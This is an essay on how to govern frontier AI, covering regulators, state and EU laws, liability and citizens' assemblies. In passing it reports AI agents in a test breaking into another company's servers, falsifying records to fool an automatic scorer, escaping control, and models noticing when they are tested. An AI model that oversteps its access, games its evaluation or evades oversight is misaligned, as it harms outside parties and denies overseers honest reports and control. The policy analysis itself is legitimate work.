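In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei takes seriously the worry that regulators may not know enough to regulate AI well. He cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Amodei says this is why Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws. Rules written in 2023 might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers.

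A regulator doesn't need to know more than the company it regulates. Staff at the Food and Drug Administration know less about a new drug than the people who spent ten years developing it, but the company has to supply the evidence and the agency can reject it. Spotting a weak argument takes fewer people than building a frontier model, though surely more than the US government's AI testing center can afford to hire.

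The comparison with drugs is also imperfect because scientists broadly agree on what a good drug trial looks like, but nobody has an equivalent test of whether a model will escape human control. Recent models can often tell when someone is testing them. A law that demanded proof of safety might therefore amount to a ban, or lead regulators to approve models on whatever evidence the companies had. For now, a regulator would be more useful for questions with clear answers, such as whether a sandbox leaks, how quickly staff can stop a training run, and whether a company has reported an accident. Most of the known failures of 2026 involved issues of this kind.

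#### Speed

Amodei compares politics to Treebeard, a walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. OpenAI's September pause lasted eleven days, while the audits required by Illinois's AI safety law, signed in July 2026, don't begin until 2028.

Making laws is much slower than enforcing them, though. In June the Commerce Department got two Anthropic models withdrawn within hours, using a power it already had. Legislators could pass one law giving a regulator the power to act quickly later. But the Commerce Department was quick partly because it did not have to explain itself, and a fairer procedure would take longer.

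#### Capture

Existing state laws give some reason to worry about regulatory capture. Illinois legislators modeled their bill on those of New York and California at the urging of industry lobbyists, who wanted a "de facto" national standard, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Amodei says Anthropic helped pass all three laws. New York's original bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill*. The final law lowered these limits to $1 million and $3 million, and Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate.

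Still, these laws do little to shut out newcomers, since their heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The large developers seem to have got rules that are easy to comply with, which is a milder kind of regulatory capture.

A captured regulator could be worse than none if a weak law made the public feel safe and gave Congress an excuse not to pass a stronger one. But self-governance is a more extreme form of capture, because the company regulates itself. Limits on officials taking industry jobs, and penalties large enough to matter to a trillion-dollar company, would do more to counter capture than having no regulator.

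#### Political misuse

The hardest objection to answer is that a president could use the power to block dangerous models to punish a company that had annoyed him. Kornbluh points out that the Supreme Court has let presidents fire the heads of most independent agencies at will. In practice, a new AI regulator might do whatever the White House wanted.

One reply is that the government already used such a power in June, without published criteria or evidence. Amodei wants any decision to block a model to go through a "well-defined administrative process", which would improve on a letter by giving a developer something to argue about in court. But a clear legal power would be easier to use than export rules that may not cover AI models, and a judge might hesitate to overrule a regulator's technical finding about national security.

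Dividing the power would help. Licensed private testers could assess a model, for example, and the regulator could block it only if the testers found a serious danger and a court promptly reviewed the decision. A president could still pressure the testers, but several organizations are harder to intimidate than one official who can be fired. So the premise holds better for a body with narrow powers than for one that can stop anything it considers unsafe.

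#### Rivals abroad

An American law cannot bind a developer in China, but this matters less if the law requires only tasks that take little time, such as writing a risk assessment or reporting an accident. Some rules would even protect the American lead. Kornbluh reports that Chinese companies used tens of thousands of fake accounts to copy American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A rule requiring better security would make this harder.

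Amodei would combine domestic regulation with controls on chip exports, a block on Chinese access to foreign data centers and stronger security for model weights. A legal limit on the speed of progress would reduce the US lead over China more than the other rules would, so the argument that regulation helps China catch up is stronger against such a limit.

### What distrust of the companies supports

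The polls alone make a weak case for regulation. About three-quarters of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but most voters also lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, so distrust would count against the regulator too. The polls are also only indirect evidence of how the companies behave, because they measure what people believe about the companies.

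Distrust of both developers and regulators is a reason to have two checks instead of one, provided the checks are reasonably independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer misses 20% of serious flaws in its models and a mediocre regulator misses 50%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 10% of the flaws, half as many as the developer would miss alone. If the regulator only reads the developer's own test results, it will miss nearly all the flaws that the developer missed, and the figure stays close to 20%. The gain also disappears if the developer becomes careless because it expects the regulator to catch its mistakes. If the developer starts missing 40% of flaws and the regulator still misses half of those, 20% get through again.

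People who trust neither companies nor officials also have a reason to prefer a statute to the informal arrangements of 2026, because a statute restricts both.

### Four laws compared

By the end of 2026, three American states and the European Union had passed binding laws on frontier AI. The state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a rough threshold for the largest models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. Illinois's SB 315 also requires audits. The EU's AI Act covers many other uses of AI, so the table gives only its rules for the most powerful general-purpose models.

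| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | The same | The same | Providers of the most powerful models on the EU market, presumed to be those trained with over 10²⁵ operations |
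| What they must disclose | A safety framework, a report on each new model, and critical incidents within 15 days | The same, but incidents within 72 hours | The same as New York, plus a redacted audit report | Technical documents and serious incidents, mostly to regulators |
| Who inspects | Nobody routinely | Nobody routinely, though a new state office can write rules | An auditor whom the developer hires each year | The EU's AI Office, which can demand documents and test models |
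| Who can stop a release on safety grounds | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | The European Commission, within the EU |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, a 3% fine would be about $2 billion. The gap between $1 million and $2 billion is probably the most important difference in the table for a company deciding whether to comply.

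The states chose transparency deliberately. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as a way to collect the evidence that later regulation will need without halting the technology's development. New York's legislators acknowledged in the text published by the New York State Senate that collective safety will partly depend on developers "taking due care". Starting with transparency was sensible when nobody knew which rules would work, but it leaves most decisions with the developers.

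The law firm Akerman points out that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that a developer is following its own framework. Illinois tries to fill this gap with audits. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment cannot depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The developer also writes the framework it is audited against, so a company with vague rules should find the audit easier to pass than one with strict rules.

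New York and Illinois avoid the funding problem that troubles voluntary evaluators by charging large developers for the cost of state oversight, much as many bank regulators charge banks. A developer that does not pay owes the money plus a penalty. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* sets the penalty for failing to file the required disclosure statement at $1,000 a day, which is too little to worry any large developer.

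New York also went further than California by giving its new office, within the Department of Financial Services, the power to write rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. The office could tighten the law without waiting for the legislature. But the public may learn little from the reports the office receives because, according to PolicyRisk, they are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

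#### A reporting duty that might miss July

SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It is doubtful that it required OpenAI to report the attack.

The three states define a "critical safety incident" in nearly the same way, and Morrison Foerster lists four kinds. Two of them, tampering with or theft of a model's weights and loss of control, count only if they lead to death or injury, and nobody was hurt in July. The July attack also caused far too little harm to count as the third kind, harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.

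That leaves a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Some of the July agents falsified records, but mainly to fool the automatic scorer, and lawyers could dispute whether that counts as deceiving OpenAI.

So hundreds of agents could break into another company without clearly triggering the duty to report. A deadline of 72 hours instead of 15 days makes no difference if the developer doesn't have to report the incident. Legislators could fix this fairly easily by adding any unauthorized access to an outside computer system to the definition of a reportable incident.

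### The EU's first test

The European Commission has the strongest powers of any regulator in the table and is already trying to use them. In October, Henna Virkkunen, who leads the EU's technology policy, said that its AI Office had sent providers of the most advanced models requests for information on security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over some documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had judged them insufficient. Legal powers give the Commission a small but real advantage over voluntary oversight. METR also found gaps in what OpenAI gave it in August, but it could only ask for more.

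*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or slip to January. The European Commission had asked the companies for more information about the summer's break-ins, including whether they affected organizations in the EU. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing their replies.

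The Act may not cover the July attack. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this doubt in October. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing or development that takes place before a company puts a model on the market or into service. The attack happened during a test, and the main model was an unreleased research prototype, so on a plain reading the exemption fits quite well.

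The best arguments on the other side come from *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary on models that developers use only internally. Pistillo argues that a company can put an AI system into service by using it itself, without selling it to anyone. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, a model also counts as being on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A developer whose staff in Europe used an unreleased model to write code might therefore have to follow the Act's rules for that model.

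Pistillo also notes difficulties with this reading. The same recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, though he thinks this covers little of what developers do, because most of their research aims at better products. He calls the matter an open question and says it is unclear which activities before deployment are exempt.

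His argument is stronger for models that employees use in their daily work than for a prototype on trial. The Commission has other possible routes in the July case. Investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not a prototype, had played a small part in the attack. If it was already on sale in Europe, OpenAI had a duty to assess and reduce its risks. The Commission could also argue that the attack on Hugging Face's servers was "testing in real world conditions", which Article 2(8) does not exempt. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape does not fit that definition well.

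If the companies' lawyers win, Europe will have a strong regulator with no authority over the stage when the incidents of 2026 happened. In the United States, California requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and New York and Illinois call for confidential summaries of those assessments every three months. But none of these states can impose a fine big enough to hurt a large developer. A better law would combine the states' coverage with the EU's penalties.

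### Whether Washington will override the states

Congress can pre-empt state laws, either by replacing them with a federal law or by forbidding them altogether. In 2025 it considered a ban on state AI regulation that would have set no federal rules in its place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the plan, and California passed SB 53 a few months later. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) presents the law as a possible template for other states while there is no federal standard.

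The White House then issued an executive order in which it directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened states with the loss of federal broadband money, according to IAPP. New York passed the RAISE Act anyway. An executive order cannot cancel a state law on its own, so the administration would have to win in court or persuade Congress.

The best argument for a single federal law is that frontier models are the same in every state, so 50 sets of rules would mostly add legal work. Differing state rules are a serious problem in some areas of AI policy, but not much of one for frontier safety so far, because the three state laws are so similar that a developer could meet nearly all their requirements by following the strictest. States also lack access to classified intelligence about threats such as biological weapons, which is a good reason to want a federal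 regulator but does not justify barring the states from acting until one exists.

Anthropic has come to support a larger role for the states during the year. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a policy framework with the same title as Amodei's essay, accepted federal pre-emption of state law if the federal law was at least as strong as the company's own proposal, but would have left matters such as child safety to the states. By November, Amodei wanted federal law to be mainly a floor that states could go beyond in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees about the floor, but he would almost reverse the framework's division of subjects. He sees room for federal pre-emption on deepfakes, content labels and child safety, but none on frontier models, except perhaps on specific points that the federal law already covers.

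Mowshowitz's division makes more sense if catastrophe is the main worry, since a weak federal law would then do the most damage by blocking a stronger state one. Illinois has a reasonable compromise that lets developers meet some of the state's requirements by following federal rules, but only if those rules are equivalent or stricter and include independent audits.

A federal law is unlikely soon. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, was more hopeful that some Republicans would cooperate after seeing how unhappy voters were about AI.

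### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's November essay is the most detailed proposal from the head of a developer. He wants a federal law to include:

- a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or begins using one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents
- mandatory testing by the government or by organizations that it licenses, with a power to block dangerous models
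- evaluators inside every frontier company, with roughly an employee's access
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- some control over how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry

In June, Amodei compared AI to aircraft and wanted the government to be able to block a model's deployment. In November, he expanded the testing principle so that the government could also block internal training and internal use. None of the three state laws grants such a power. A regulator that had it could have stopped the kind of test that went wrong in July, if it had known about the test.

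The principles on speed are much vaguer. Amodei suggests a waiting period before a developer may use a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve later models. Whether the rule applies depends on what counts as "significantly". A developer could train a series of models, each slightly better than the last, and argue that the waiting period applied to none of them. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a waiting period, but they would still need a measure of capability that the industry could not easily game. His last principle does not include a number.

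Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Karpf had already complained in September that Amodei consistently favors regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as requiring its rivals to adopt tests and audits that it already uses. This is a fair criticism of the principles on risk assessments and embedded evaluators, which would place little burden on Anthropic. It is less convincing about the testing principle, because Anthropic is probably ahead and so has more to lose than its rivals if the government can stop training runs.

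Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to believe that competent management and moderate caution can make AI safe enough, but asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz grants that good safeguards solve most of the problems with today's models, but he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If he is right, a law that brought every developer up to those standards would spread an inadequate method, and auditors would certify that developers were following it.

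That is a serious objection to any law that only makes companies follow their own procedures, and Illinois's audits are vulnerable to it. Amodei's proposal is less vulnerable, because a regulator could block a model even if the developer had followed every procedure. He also conceded in June that the most powerful models may soon be less like aircraft and more like nuclear materials, and might then need harsher rules. But he did not say what evidence should trigger those rules, and by his own account legislators are too slow to wait for the evidence before they start writing them.

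### Kornbluh's faster regulator

Kornbluh has thought more carefully about the slowness of regulation than the other reformers. She objects to Congress's usual practice of passing a vague law and leaving an expert agency to work out what it means. She argues that industries capture these agencies and that the agencies' procedures take years. Judges also no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear law, so a vague AI law would be easy to challenge.

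She would therefore put specific duties and firm deadlines into the statute, along with default rules that take effect if the regulator misses a deadline. Congress did this for hazardous waste in 1984, when it ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards by fixed dates. Any waste without a standard by the final deadline could no longer go into landfills. The agency issued its last large batch of standards in May 1990, just as the deadline arrived.

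A default rule works only if it is stricter than the industry wants. Companies that produced hazardous waste had a reason to help the agency finish on time, because the default was a ban. If the default for AI were a mild reporting duty, developers would benefit from delaying the real standards. Senator Mark Kelly's proposal would give federal agencies six months to define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. The proposal might work very quickly if it were combined with a default that barred new frontier training runs until the standards existed, though Congress would find such a default hard to pass.

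Kornbluh also wants the regulator to have its own source of money, like the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is funded through the Federal Reserve instead of by yearly votes in Congress. Independent funding protects a regulator from Congress, but not from a president who can choose its leader. In 2025 the bureau's acting director, a Trump appointee, declined to request its next payment.

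In case a hostile president won't enforce the federal rules, she would let state attorneys general enforce them and let citizens sue, as they can under many environmental laws. Giving this power to the attorneys general is the best part of her plan, because no president controls all of them. Citizens' suits would probably achieve less, because federal courts require people who sue to show a concrete injury of their own, and a slightly higher chance of a catastrophe might not count. Illinois's law bars private lawsuits.

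Other parts of her plan depend on knowledge that nobody has yet. She would require companies to prove that a model meets safety standards, and independent testers would check the proof. For now, it is much easier to write standards for the security of a test environment or a working off switch than for a model's loyalty.

### Using the laws that already exist

Karpf cites Lina Khan's view that the Federal Trade Commission, which she chaired from 2021 to 2025, could enforce existing laws much more aggressively and hold the industry liable for the harm its products cause. This would not require a new statute, which a president could veto.

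The commission can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Because likely injury is enough, the commission does not have to wait for an accident. In December 2023, under Khan, it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, after the company's system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. The commission could perhaps treat the release of a badly tested AI agent in the same way.

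But consumer law only partly fits the dangers of 2026. Hugging Face was the victim of a test, not a customer with a complaint about a product. The commission also usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice. It is open to the same political influence as a new regulator would be, since its current leaders answer to a president who wants faster AI development. Khan shows that the government could do more without new laws, but a commission led by someone else may choose not to.

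Private lawsuits do not depend on who is president. If a developer carelessly causes harm, its victims can sue for damages, and that threat should make the developer more careful. Liability also covers dangers that no legislator foresaw, so it is a good answer to the Collingridge dilemma. Amodei wants to keep liability in full, so that complying with AI regulations would not shield a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but says it is not enough on its own, because "the incentives do not line up".

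An example with invented risks shows why. Suppose a developer is worth $1.5 trillion, about what Anthropic was worth when it went public. It can gain $30 billion by releasing a model early, but the release has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, more than three times the gain, so the developer should wait. But its shareholders can lose at most the $1.5 trillion the company is worth, so their expected loss is only $15 billion. The early release looks profitable to them even if the courts would take everything the company has.

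Liability therefore works well for harms a company can afford to pay for, but badly for catastrophes. Regulation and lawsuits can also make each other more effective. Victims often cannot prove negligence without the developer's records, and a duty to report incidents would create some of those records. Kornbluh suggests that breaking a safety rule could count as evidence of negligence. A bill by Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs would make developers liable for injuries they could reasonably have foreseen, with steeper penalties for deliberate violations.

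Lawsuits are also a poor response to near misses. Hugging Face could perhaps sue OpenAI over the July attack, but it would recover little because the attack did little damage. A court would not make OpenAI pay for what a more capable swarm might have done.

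## Who may decide how much risk is acceptable

Suppose two regulators, Ana and Ben, must decide whether a developer may release a new model. They agree about all the evidence. The model will speed up medical research enough to save 10,000 lives, but there is a 2% chance that it will cause a disaster that kills 100,000 people. Ana would release it because the expected number of deaths is 2,000, a fifth of the number of lives saved. Ben would refuse because most of the people who might die are not the patients who would benefit, and nobody has asked them whether they accept the risk. He also thinks killing people is worse than failing to save them.

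The two disagree about whether it is right to gamble with some people's lives to save others. A better safety test would not settle this, because Ben could still refuse even if the test lowered the risk estimate from 2% to 1% and both of them believed it. That question may have a correct answer, but knowing how to train a neural network does not help anyone find it.

The 2% estimate is a technical judgement about what is likely to happen, but deciding whether to accept that risk is a value judgement about what is worth risking and who should bear the risk. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* leaves technical questions to experts, who know what is possible, and says the public should work out what is desirable.

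In practice, technical questions about risk are harder to separate from value judgements. California's law treats an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and that threshold is a policy choice rather than a scientific finding. An evaluator with weak evidence of a flaw has to weigh the risk of a false alarm against the risk of missing a danger before reporting anything. So experts who try to answer only the technical question usually make some value judgements too, often without noticing.

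### Rule by those who know best

The argument for letting experts decide everything is old and worth taking seriously. In the *Republic*, Plato compares a badly governed state to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm although none of them has learned to navigate. Frontier AI is complicated, some mistakes with it could be permanent, and most voters cannot tell a good safety argument from a bad one. If the people who understand it best would make the fewest mistakes, everyone might be safer leaving the decisions to them.

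The political scientist Robert Dahl replied to this argument in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985). He took the word "guardianship" from Plato, who called his ideal rulers guardians. Dahl admitted that the United States already had something close to guardianship over nuclear weapons, because a few officials and strategists made the decisions and most citizens knew little about them.

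He replied that governing well takes more than technical knowledge. Rulers also need sound moral judgement about which goals to pursue, and they must want to serve the public rather than themselves. A strategist could estimate how many people a missile would kill, but had no special insight into whether the government should threaten a foreign city to deter its leaders. A navigator's skill doesn't entitle him to choose the passengers' destination, or how bad a storm they should risk to arrive a day early.

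This reply applies well to developers, who have the best claim to technical knowledge but no particular claim to moral judgement, and who have an enormous financial interest in the outcome.

Ordinary voters lack the technical knowledge, though, and their ignorance can also hurt other people. The philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that people have a right not to have incompetent decisions forced on them, even by a majority. Dahl would leave missile design to experts, but he distinguished delegating authority, which citizens can take back, from alienating it, which is permanent. Passengers delegate a great deal to aviation engineers, and this works because an elected government can inspect the engineers' work and change the rules.

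### Altman's trade

In an interview that Politico published on October 4, Sam Altman explained why OpenAI's guardrails are looser than Anthropic's. He said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and for "people having the agency". Austin, who quotes the remark, objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice.

Altman is right that no useful technology is free of harm. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads, and hardly anyone wants to ban cars. Strict guardrails also do harm, for example when a model refuses to answer a frightened patient. His point about agency is reasonable when users take the risk themselves. But if a model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the hospital's patients did not choose that risk.

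Austin's objection needs a qualification, because nobody elected Dario Amodei either, and his stricter guardrails also make choices for other people. The heads of car companies are unelected too, but they decide how much risk to build into a car within limits that elected governments have set, so their authority is delegated in Dahl's sense. Congress has set hardly any such limits for frontier AI. Altman is therefore making a value judgement for the world mostly because nobody with a better claim to make it has done so.

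Austin also writes that the vast majority of people would refuse Altman's trade, and cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 63% of Americans favored pausing AI development and data center construction to put safeguards in place. Support for a pause does not show that people would reject every bad outcome, and poll answers depend on the wording. Altman may be right about what people would accept after thinking it over, but he would have to ask them.

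### What Landemore and Tang propose

A citizens' assembly is one way to ask the public. Organizers choose its members by lot, usually adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education. The members then hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Dahl proposed a similar body, a "minipopulus" of perhaps a thousand random citizens who would study one issue for a year. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had counted almost 600 citizens' assemblies by November 2021, according to DemocracyNext's *AI governance*.

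Landemore and Tang want a global assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both developers and national governments. It would help set the pace of frontier AI and reassure each side in the stag hunt that the others were slowing down too. Embedded evaluators could supply the facts, but someone other than the developers has to decide the limits.

Landemore worked out more of the practical details a month earlier, in a plan of her own. She would prefer several years of face-to-face deliberation around the world, which she, Tang and Andrew Sorota had called for in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023). Because there may not be time, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposes three stages:

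1. ChatGPT, Gemini and other popular AI services ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and what it should never do. Within months, AI models turn the answers into a short draft, broken down by region where people disagree.
2. People from around the world discuss and revise the draft with one another online, while AI systems facilitate.
3. Countries hold their own assemblies, with referendums where possible. Their results go to a final global assembly, convened by the United Nations, which can approve, amend or replace the earlier drafts.

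No court could enforce the result. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments violate every day but critics can still use to hold them to account. She expects states and companies to comply because they would otherwise lose diplomatic credibility, a place in joint safety research, and favorable access to chips and computing power.

The first stage is the weakest part of the plan. The companies would own both the services used to ask the questions and the models used to summarize the answers. Landemore cites an investigation in which The Economist compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average person's. She answers that later stages could correct the draft and that many constitutions we now respect began by excluding half the population. Her answer is fair, but a first draft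 tends to shape what follows, so the demand in the joint essay for independence from developers seems wiser.

### What earlier assemblies achieved

Assemblies have already dealt with difficult subjects, including AI. The details of the Taiwanese assembly below come from Tang, the digital minister at the time. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the Swiss assembly, and *Gen(Z)AI*, by Hayes, Linley-Mota and colleagues, describes the Canadian one.

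| Assembly | Members | Method | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 2016–18, abortion and other topics | 99 citizens and a chair | Weekends of evidence from experts and campaigners, then secret ballots | A referendum in which 66% voted to repeal the abortion ban |
| France, 2019–20, climate | 150 | Seven sessions over nine months | 149 proposals, many of which the government weakened or dropped |
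| Global Assembly, 2021, climate | 100 | Online meetings with interpreters | A declaration at the UN climate summit in Glasgow, binding on nobody |
| Taiwan, 2024, AI-generated scam ads | 447 | 44 online tables of about ten | A law the same year that made large platforms verify advertisers |
| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025, AI | 40 | Deliberation, alongside a survey of 734 residents | 20 published proposals |
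| Canada, AI and online harms | 100, aged 17 to 23 | Seven months in four cities, plus online contributions from thousands | Published recommendations |

The larger assemblies did not reliably have more effect. Ireland's and Taiwan's mattered most, and in both cases the people who could change the law had asked for the advice. Such a request does not guarantee action, however. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the French assembly's proposals "without filter", but its members later gave his government an average mark of 3.3 out of 10 for its response. Carnegie Endowment (2023) concluded from the Global Assembly that institutions won't carry out citizens' proposals without pressure from outside.

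Taiwan's method is the most relevant to AI, but its success is easy to overrate. The government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and recruited about one member for every 450 messages. An AI system at each table produced summaries, encouraged quiet people to speak and cut interruptions short. According to Tang, a proposal went forward only if everyone at the table could accept it, so the most drastic ideas were dropped.

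That rule suits scam advertising, which has few defenders, but it would work less well for the pace of AI. If 10% of people would never accept a slowdown, the chance that a table of ten includes none of them is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Nearly two-thirds of the tables therefore could not propose a slowdown, even if everyone else wanted one. If the tables agreed on nothing else, developers would carry on as before, so requiring near-unanimity favors those who benefit from inaction.

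Developers have run large consultations too. In 2022 Meta had nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discuss bullying in virtual reality. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, collected principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them, which was less biased than the standard model in some areas. But in January 2026 Anthropic published a new "constitution" for Claude that a small internal team had written with advice from the model and a few outside experts. Landemore, who advised OpenAI on a similar program, concludes that the companies have shown they can consult the public and lack only the will. Consultation does not reduce a company's power if the company can ignore the results.

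### Speed, competence, evidence and power

Ireland's assembly first met 19 months before the abortion referendum, and a frontier developer may release several generations of models in that time. No assembly could have decided what OpenAI should do in the hours after its September escape. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* sensibly proposes that citizens agree in advance on the limits within which officials may act in an emergency, then review afterwards whether the officials kept to them. But this works only for emergencies that somebody foresaw, and few people before July were planning for 700 agents attacking a company to learn how a test scored them.

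The members' lack of expertise is a smaller problem than it seems, since they would not have to estimate the danger themselves. They could decide, for example, that no developer may continue a training run if most independent evaluators on a panel put the risk of disaster above 1%. Ana and Ben could argue about whether 1% is the right limit without knowing any computer science. But experts' estimates of the danger range from almost zero to over 90%, so the choice of panel might matter more than the choice of threshold. Laypeople are poorly placed to judge which experts to believe.

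A more serious problem is that whoever controls the evidence can steer the result. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes an American council of 100 citizens with two-year terms who would choose among constitutions for AI models. They would first spend three months learning about AI from materials compiled by experts in government and industry. Three months is generous, but those two groups have the most to gain from a relaxed public. It would help to let critics write half the materials and let members call their own witnesses, but the developers' secrecy would remain a problem. METR had to redact most of its best evidence about Anthropic, and a company that worries about six evaluators leaking its secrets is unlikely to trust 100 citizens with them.

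Past assemblies most clearly support the objection that a global citizens' assembly would lack power. Tech Policy Press' *Could a global citizens assembly rebalance the nationalist AI arms race* complains that few of the many experiments in citizen deliberation on AI have had a realistic plan for influencing anyone. Landemore's reasons for complying with an assembly are also weakest where they matter most. Threatening to withhold chips from the United States would achieve little, because American companies design the best ones. A reputation that builds over decades, like that of the Universal Declaration, would come too late if AI seized power within a year. Kornbluh quotes Paul Christiano, of OpenAI's board, as calling that risk "meaningful".

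Choosing members by global lottery makes compliance even harder. A permanent Global Citizens' Assembly met for the first time in January 2026, with 105 members from more than 60 countries, and DeSmog's *As the UN General Assembly Turns 80* (2026) reported that the assembly planned to discuss AI later in the year, after food and climate. If its 105 seats were divided by population, about 18 would go to people from China and four to Americans. That is fair to individuals, but it is hard to imagine any American president accepting it. The sample is also small. Tang argues that random groups of 1,000 or 10,000 tend to reach the same conclusions, which is plausible, but a group of 105 has a margin of error of nearly 10 percentage points, so another draw could easily reverse a vote of 55 to 50.

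The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* objects that research on AI and democracy pays too much attention to random selection and deliberation, and too little to lasting publics such as parties, unions and campaigns. These groups can keep pressing for a decision for years, while an assembly disbands when its work is done. This seems right, and it may explain the Irish result better than anything about the assembly's design. Campaigners had been fighting over abortion for decades and were still active when the referendum was held.

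### Assemblies and elected legislatures

Austin thinks any legitimate system for governing AI must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. Those requirements are sensible, and none of the bodies now making decisions about frontier AI meets all of them.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. They say they modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. But Austin points out that a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees the brokers' authority, and no similar agency would oversee the AI companies' version. The new authority could publish useful rules, but it would represent three companies, and the public could not remove anyone who ran it.

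In principle, the Trump administration has a stronger claim to decide how much risk is acceptable, because voters elected the president. But it has kept its framework for testing new models secret, and voters cannot hold officials responsible for decisions they never hear about.

Congress comes closest to being a legitimate body to decide how much risk is acceptable. It debates and votes in public, its members have to face the voters, and it can compel a developer to obey. But it doesn't represent everyone at risk, because a disaster would also harm people abroad, who have no vote. Most Americans also rank AI so far below the cost of living that a member of Congress risks little by listening to the industry instead of them. An assembly of citizens chosen by lottery can be more representative than a legislature, and its members have no donors to please, but it is much less accountable. Voters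 can't remove its members, and once the meetings are over, nobody has to answer for the advice.

An assembly should therefore advise the legislature, which should make the decision. Congress could ask an assembly what level of risk is tolerable and commit to voting publicly on its answer, with written reasons if Congress rejects it. Paris has tried a closer partnership. Its permanent assembly drafts legislation with elected officials, as Claudia Chwalisz describes in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. None of this helps people outside the country concerned, for whom a global assembly, even a powerless one, may be the only forum available.

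### Handing the decision to AI

In November the debate turned to whether people should make these decisions at all. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, covered Anthropic employees who favor handing many decisions to superintelligent AI. It described a debate over stepping aside for a "utopia ruled by god in a box" and cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI.

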